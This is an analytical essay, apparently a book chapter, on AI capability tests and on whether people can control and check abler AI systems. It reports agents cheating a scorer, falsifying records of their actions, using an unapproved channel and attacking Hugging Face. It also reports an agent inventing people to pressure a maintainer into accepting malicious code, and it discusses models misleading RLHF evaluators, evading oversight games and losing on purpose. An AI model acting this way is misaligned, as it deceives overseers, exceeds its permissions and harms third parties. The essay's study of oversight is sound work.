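Even when a test has a clear measure of success, the result can depend on how the testers set it up. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the environments, but the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

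On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It tested the same model with two different harnesses, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that relied on features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a task gets longer.

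The lower score makes sense for comparing Astra with a rival's model, but the higher one is more relevant to what an AI system can do, since a company can sell the model and its harness together. OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Even a perfect score would show only that a system has caught up with people, because people already solve everything in the test.

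A test run by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has become too easy. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In January 2026, METR listed this "time horizon" as 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours.

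In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a test had only five tasks that long, one lucky run would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points and could move its estimated horizon by many hours. A model that completed all five might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. These figures therefore cannot show that a model can do a month's work, but their unreliability is no reason to think that progress has stopped. Even a reliable horizon of 16 hours would mean that the model fails half the time at tasks of that length, which skilled people can complete.

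### From a list of tasks to nearly all intellectual work

Samuel's draughts program had already established claim 1. The 2026 results also remove one reason to doubt claim 2, since original mathematics was among the things people least expected machines to do. But adding more tasks to the list would not establish claim 2, because of how tasks get onto the list.

Suppose that a system surpassed the best people at only 90 per cent of all kinds of intellectual work. If researchers drew 50 kinds at random, the chance that it would win at every one of them would be

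0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or one in two hundred. Fifty wins in a row would therefore be good evidence that the true share was higher than 90 per cent. But researchers don't choose their tests at random. They choose work that they can score cheaply, and companies train their models on the same sort of work because training needs scores too. A system could win a thousand contests in mathematics, programming and games and still be poor at running a school, where nobody agrees on the score. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

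Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the same pattern. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, systems could become dangerous long before claim 2 is true. The case studies give some reason for doubt, because their agents failed at the part of AI research that is hardest to test. But other parts, such as making a model train faster, are easy to score, and progress there might be enough.

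A convincing test of claim 2 would draw jobs at random from a list of the intellectual work people do, including management, teaching, diplomacy and scholarship. The AI system and leading people in each field would get the same vague instructions, the same resources and as much time as the job normally takes, which might be months. Nobody would choose the system's approach or help it when it got stuck. Experts and the people who needed the work would judge the results without knowing which were the system's. If they preferred the system's work by a wide margin in nearly every field, and did so again with a new random selection of jobs, claim 2 would be hard to deny.

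## Whether the abler side wins when interests conflict

An AI system that surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work could still lose a conflict with them. Those who expect it to win assume that the abler side would foresee whatever the weaker side tried. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that control depends on power, and people would begin with nearly all of it. Nobody has measured how large an advantage in resources would offset a given disadvantage in ability between people and AI systems, though chess players have measured this for games in which the weaker player starts with more pieces.

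### Chess with a piece missing

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating formula behind the forecast for Carlsen against Stockfish. For a player with a lead of d rating points, it gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings can each expect half a point. A lead of 400 points gives

1 / (1 + 10⁻¹) = 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91,

and a lead of 800 points gives

1 / (1 + 10⁻²) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99.

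The weaker player can therefore hope for about nine points in a hundred games in the first case and one in the second.

The formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine developed by volunteers, also has versions that play at "odds", or with a handicap. In November 2025, 19 strong players met at a club in Jerusalem to play slow games against it for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook. It therefore scored 22 points, or 71 per cent, which the formula converts into a lead of 155 rating points. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2,166, so without the rook it performed like a player rated 2,321, roughly the standard of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster.

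A top engine with all its pieces is rated around 3,500, so a player rated 2,166 could expect about one point in 2,000 games against it. With an extra rook, the players in Jerusalem scored nine points in 31 games. These figures are as rough as the forecast for Carlsen, and many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, but the rook clearly made an enormous difference.

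Winning still wasn't easy. No player with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, as judged by another engine, beat Leela at rook odds, and some with scores above 90 lost. Leela keeps the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlook something.

Time helps people almost as much as material does. In fast games, with three minutes for each player and two extra seconds per move, Leela started without a rook against some of the world's top 50 players and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2,909, nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost a match to Leela at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

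In March 2026 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela on his home computers, offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player to score more than half over 30 fast games in a row. Leela would start without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the most generous time limit he allowed, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14. The players could draw fairly easily because the engine would usually repeat moves when it was far behind. If people needed only to keep control, and not to defeat an AI system outright, a smaller advantage might be enough.

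The handicap people need has also grown. At knight odds, with 15 minutes for each player and ten extra seconds per move, the engine Komodo Dragon had scored 7 points from 21 games against grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that in 2024 a version of Leela trained specially for handicap games scored 15 from 18 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. By the formula, Komodo Dragon performed 120 points below its opponents and Leela 280 points above Lenderman, a difference of 400 points if the grandmasters were equally strong. An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that the replies will be perfect, so in a losing position little in its design favors the moves a person would find most confusing. The new version was trained to play against opponents who make mistakes.

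More thinking time could still change the result. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang won only one of 14 faster games at knight odds, losing six and drawing seven. Benjamin, rated about 200 points below Liang, then won an eight-game slow match over three days, with two wins, one loss and five draws.

In a conflict with AI systems, people would start with a far larger advantage than an extra rook in chess. But the AI systems might be able to gather resources, such as money and allies, before anyone realised that their aims were opposed to people's. A chess engine that starts a rook down can't earn money or recruit allies, and its opponent can see the whole board and knows that a game is in progress.

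### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

The weaker side can sometimes win without extra resources by finding a weakness that the stronger side fails to see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues looked for such a weakness in KataGo, a Go program that even top professionals normally cannot beat. They trained a second program to defeat KataGo by having it play many games against a fixed copy. Human amateurs could beat this second program, yet it came to win more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

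A Go player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacking program got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones, though a competent human player would have noticed it in time.

People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, with both set to search very deeply before each move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He beat that program again after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap that a strong player might give a beginner.

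KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), many of the same researchers tested how well this worked. They trained their attack further against the strengthened version of December 2023, and it won 65 per cent of the games. The developer then added positions from the new attack, and the researchers trained another attack. It won 56 per cent of its games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 16 times as deeply as in the earlier test. The extra training made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The researchers note that people can easily handle the positions that defeated it.

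These results give some hope to people who may have to control abler systems, because they show that a highly skilled system can have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. But a computer found the weakness, not Pelrine, and the search required a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. AI companies can search copies of their own models for weaknesses in the same way. An AI system that had escaped and could learn from experience would be harder to beat a second time.

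The same results should worry the people who build safeguards for AI systems. Like KataGo's developer, they often fix a weakness after somebody has found it, and a capable opponent can then look for another.

### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

People have weaknesses too, and an AI system could look for them just by talking. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants, who held 18,978 conversations in total.

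In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Participants were randomly assigned to a person or an AI model and were not told which. Some participants instead chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject, so that the researchers could subtract any change that persuasion had not caused.

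| Human persuaders | Average effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They put more facts in their messages as a result, but did not become measurably more persuasive. The AI's lead over them, measured separately within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

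AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The persuaders who made more factual claims also changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. If a messaging company enforced a limit on message length, it might therefore protect people from AI persuasion, much as having more time per move helps them at chess.

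In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier donation experiment on the grounds that people often give to charity anyway. That objection is weaker here, because the canvassers asked the same kind of people for the same money. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's own interests, so the experiment does not test their prediction that AI would be no better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests.

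Most of the persuasion had worn off five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

The participants had volunteered to talk with strangers by text. A friend, or a good salesman in the same room, might do better than the people in the study. The participants also had no reason to be wary, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI system could talk a security officer into giving it access.

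### The incidents of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, were being tested on their hacking skills, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had never approved, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had already found a way to cheat on the tasks and were trying to keep the automatic scorer from detecting it.

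For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tried to falsify records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the scorer.

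OpenAI's staff had seen some of the evidence weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed both the unapproved channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led other staff to the channel, and they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

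Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, largely with the help of its own AI, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack's height and 23 days after the June alert. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned they had already been cancelled.

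The agents overcame computer defences, but they did not need to outsmart OpenAI's staff, who had seen the warning signs and misjudged them. Hugging Face was watching for intruders and still lost some internal data. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended.

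Later that month, an agent did try to outsmart someone during one of AISI's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

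In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and an automatic alert about unusual network traffic reached AISI's security team on 28 July. The team stopped the runs within about an hour. But the alert came from general monitoring, since AISI had not set up real-time monitoring for this exercise. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

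The maintainer's refusal shows that a careful person can resist deception by a very capable model. But an agent can approach many people and needs only one of them to give in. Suppose each maintainer has a 95 per cent chance of refusing. If an agent approaches fifty of them and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will accept the code is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The agent would also give fifty people a chance to report it, and a single report might stop the agent if other maintainers heard about it in time.

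### How much weight the incidents can bear

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* offers a way to judge such evidence. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, persuasion and a system's ability to copy itself. Three of its six authors separately rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in the real world. If a study clearly failed on any of these points, they classed its evidence as speculative.

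They judged six of the eight properties, including deception and persuasion, "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is small. The evidence on whether systems can copy themselves was contradictory, and the best study of whether models understand their own situation suggested they do not. No study gave strong evidence that its results would hold in the real world.

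Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which opposes building superintelligence. The team chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than reassuring ones. The selection therefore probably made the evidence for loss of control look stronger, but the team still found it weak.

The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out both July incidents and the 2026 persuasion study. The incidents involved real organisations that had not agreed to take part, which addresses a weakness of the older studies, but they are harder to interpret. AISI does not know when the agent understood that its actions affected real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. If it thought the maintainer was fictional, its lies show more about its ability to deceive than about its willingness to deceive real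 people, though the maintainer would have faced the same danger.

It is also hard to estimate from the incidents how often agents would behave like this. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which would lead an agent to conclude wrongly that it had to break the rules to succeed. The rate could be much lower in ordinary use, where developers leave their filters on.

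The review expresses doubt that researchers can responsibly produce realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties. To find out whether a system could escape and survive on its own, they might have to let it try. Accidents can supply some of the missing evidence if somebody investigates them properly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was much narrower. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies.

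### A test with real defenders

Even a thorough investigation would explain only one conflict. Researchers would need a long series of contests to find out how often the abler side wins, and they would have to be able to change the handicap, as Kaufman does with Leela. One team could run a realistic copy of a company, with its usual staff, security tools and trusted AI systems. An AI system would try to gain lasting control of the company's computers without the team's permission. The team would know that an attack might come during a period of several months, but not when or how.

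The researchers would repeat the contest with more capable attackers and different defences, such as more staff, stricter limits on access, or longer delays before an important action takes effect. They could then create a scale, similar to the chess ratings, that shows how much protection people need against an attacker of a given ability. Some researchers already use rating gaps to study oversight.

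If ordinary precautions kept working as the attackers improved, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence that people can control systems more capable than themselves. If each new generation of models needed a much larger handicap, until no company could practically impose one that worked, the evidence would favour those who expect the abler side to win. The record of chess games at knight odds shows that a handicap large enough for people against one engine may be too small against engines built a few years later.

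A victory for the defenders would be harder to interpret than a defeat because, if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, an attacker that expected a more important conflict later might lose on purpose. Researchers could reduce this doubt by training the attacker specifically to win, as Wang and colleagues did with their Go program, and by checking whether it also did its best when it had no sign of being tested. They still could not test a superintelligence before one existed.

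## Whether people can check work they could not have done

A team defending a company against a more capable AI system would have to recognise attacks that nobody on the team could have invented. People can judge some work that they could not have done. A diner who cannot cook can tell that the soup is too salty, although he cannot tell by tasting it whether it will make him ill. If people could judge AI systems' work as reliably as the diner judges saltiness, they would not have to lose control when the systems surpassed them, because they could reject bad work and correct the systems that produced it.

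### Why an answer can be easier to check than to find

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. She can try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and on her twenty-third attempt she will find that

8,051 = 83 × 97.

Anyone she tells can confirm this with one multiplication.

The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows quickly as the numbers get larger. At a meeting in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and showed that the product equalled 2⁶⁷ − 1. Finding the two numbers had reportedly taken him "three years of Sundays". In 2020 researchers split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the factors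 back together in a tiny fraction of a second.

The factors of a number are easy to check because anyone can multiply them, but a chess move doesn't carry the evidence that it is good. If an engine recommends giving up a rook, an amateur can confirm that the move is legal, but he can't tell whether it is good without working through the possible replies, which is the work he could not do in the first place.

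### What a proof checker confirms

Mathematicians can make a proof almost as mechanical to check as a multiplication by writing it in Lean. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This test requires no understanding of why the proof works, which is how Lean could accept a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that no person yet fully understood. The author's ability and honesty don't affect the result either, so a superintelligence could not use persuasion to get a bad step past a correct kernel. It could look for a bug in the kernel, but people can guard against that by using several checkers, as they did with the Riemann proof.

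Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement somebody wrote down, which may not be the statement they meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers withdraw more than they have. An engineer writes this as "the balance after every withdrawal is at least zero" and represents balances with Lean's natural numbers, which cannot be negative. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is zero, so 30 − 50 = 0. The engineer's statement is therefore true of any program, and Lean would accept the proof even for a program that pays out £50 from an account holding £30.

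Somebody who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement. That was manageable for the Riemann Hypothesis because its statement is short and familiar to mathematicians, but a full description of what a hospital's software should do might be as long and confusing as the software.

Most decisions cannot be stated as theorems. If a minister asks an AI system whether to raise the retirement age, a program can check the arithmetic in its advice, but no program can prove that the forecasts are sound or that the advice takes the right things into account. Events may show whether the advice was good, but perhaps twenty years too late. Until then, she has to judge the advice by reading it and asking questions.

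### Training on human approval

AI companies already rely on such judgments when they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The company then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the first model may learn to give more of them.

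Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the story. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

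Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made the evaluators much more likely to accept wrong work:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the model was trained with the reward model built for the task, the evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of its answers, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, rather than training on human ratings directly. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.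 The trained model then wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even when the programs were wrong.

The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious faults. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases was not enough to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

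They made these repairs only for the general reward model and did not repeat the test with human evaluators. They also found that with the newer model, accuracy stopped falling during training even when the stories were cut short, so the missing text does not explain everything. But their results suggest that the original figures exaggerate how much ordinary training would mislead people.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. People who could not follow a far more capable system's evidence would be much like a reward model that had never seen the story. But the model in the experiment usually could not see the evidence either, so it had no way to win approval by being right. A more capable system could win approval that way, and it might often be the easiest way to do so.

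### Debate and weak supervisors

Judges may do better with help. Researchers call the search for such help scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In an encouraging early result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

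In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a less capable judge. A judge who could not check a thousand-page report might still follow the debaters as they narrowed their disagreement to one paragraph, then read that paragraph. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. When a weaker language model was the judge, its accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent.

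These judges were at a disadvantage because they could not see a text, but the main problem for a person facing a superintelligence would be that it is more capable. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in both situations later in 2024. Debate helped weaker models judge questions about a text they could not see, but the results were mixed in subjects such as mathematics, where the debaters had no hidden text and their advantage was greater ability.

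Another approach lets the weaker side do the teaching. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, mistakes included. GPT-4 ended up more accurate than its teacher. To measure how much more, they compared it with a GPT-4 trained on correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

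If the teacher scores 60, its student 84, and a student trained on correct answers 90, the teacher's student has recovered 24 of the 30 points in the gap, or 80 per cent. The best method recovered close to 80 per cent on language tasks when the difference between the two models was largest. But when Burns and colleagues used ordinary training to teach the student to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, it recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

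GPT-4 could surpass its teacher because it already had most of the ability it needed, and the teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to do. It was unlikely to copy mistakes that followed no pattern. But people's mistakes often follow patterns, so a very capable model could learn to predict what people believe and repeat it, including their errors.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

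Each of these experiments tested only a few combinations of strong and weak models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap in ability widens. They had many language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it, and rated both sides with the formula used for chess. They related each model's skill at the games to a public rating of its general ability. The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below that of the system it oversees.

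| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debates gave the judge almost no help. Debate's success rate looks by far the highest, but a judge who guesses will be right half the time, while a player making random choices in the other games would almost never win.

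The figures already assume that the overseers use the best number of intermediate steps. In a chain of this kind, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, much as Pachocki hopes AI systems will help align their successors. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each one works nine times in ten, the chance that seven in a row work is

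0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

Some of the results are more hopeful. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Stronger models won more often at hiding backdoors in code, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors they wrote were no harder to spot than those written by weaker models.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and in the wargame another language model decided whether the escape succeeded. For the debate game, they assumed the two debaters would oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to fool the judge. An overseer could look for signs of cooperation in the systems' written reasoning, although Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to monitor its models' reasoning is declining.

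### Work that arrives too fast

People can also fail to check work they understand. Wiener's argument that criticism may come too late applies even to easy work if there is enough of it.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for approval. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026.

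The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with written comments from people fell from about 39 per cent to about 21 per cent.

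Reviewers commented on more pull requests by the end than in the earlier period, though on a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, they commented on about 39, and 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before. Reviewers commented on about 21% of these, or 65, while about 32%, or 99, had no human review, roughly nine times as many as before.

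The available measures showed no collapse in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss faults that take longer to appear or make the code harder to maintain. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so its output probably rose more than it would at most companies.

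Public AI projects show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those that did. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many AI agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

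People can partly solve the problem of speed by checking a random sample. If one change in a hundred had a serious fault, the chance of examining 300 random changes and finding none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A company that thoroughly examines a random sample of 300 changes and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a hundred of all the changes is faulty. But if an AI system hid a single backdoor among 10,000 changes, a sample of that size would include it only 3 per cent of the time. Sampling also does not help a reviewer who would not recognise the fault when she saw it.

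### Learning what the system knows

Judges might need less help if they could learn from the system they are judging. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach ideas from AlphaZero to four chess grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

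AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these numbers for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information missing from human games and another AI program could learn it from examples. Then they picked positions that illustrated each pattern and used them as puzzles.

Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of puzzles, then studied those moves and the play it predicted would follow, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. From the first test to the last, their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. These percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth, in which case their combined score would have risen from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24.

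In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to that square. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever once he saw it. He had found none of AlphaZero's plans in his first four puzzles on this theme, and found two out of four afterwards.

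The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and some puzzles may have been easier than others. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, though players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes before choosing another. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle on one theme before the lesson, then missed the right move in a later one.

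The results show that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned, but not how much, because Schut and colleagues deliberately discarded ideas that were hard to teach. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. A person who learned a few of a system's ideas might catch some mistakes she would otherwise have missed, but still be unable to judge its work as a whole.

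### Planting mistakes on purpose

Airport security services test their staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. Researchers could test oversight similarly. They would collect work in law, medicine, engineering and public policy that leading specialists had already examined at length, and put serious mistakes into some of it. Capable AI systems trained to win approval would then defend all of it to judges who knew less than the specialists. The judges could use debates, AI critics and explanations, but would have no more time than an ordinary job allows.

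The researchers would count how many mistakes the judges accepted and how much good work they rejected, then repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the judges kept catching nearly all the mistakes as the models improved, people would have good reason to think they could check work they could not have done. If the judges caught a smaller share each time, even with the best help available, people would need to limit what the systems could do in ways that didn't depend on anyone judging their work.

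Companies would have to run the same test on their own staff, because a method that works in a laboratory helps only if people use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and points out that a company may skip oversight it is able to do because it takes time or money. After the software company moved most of its reviewing to AI, for example, it could have put known faults into its pull requests and counted how many got through.

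Tests of whether judges can spot wrong answers cannot cover work that is beyond every specialist, because nobody would know which answers were wrong. The only guide would be the judges' record on easier work, which would be a poor guide if the systems made kinds of mistakes that nobody had thought to plant in the tests.

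## Whether people keep their judgement when they rely on abler systems

A reviewer who can catch an AI system's mistakes today may be unable to catch them after relying on it for ten years. People who lost their judgement this way could give up control without noticing, because those who should object would no longer see anything wrong.

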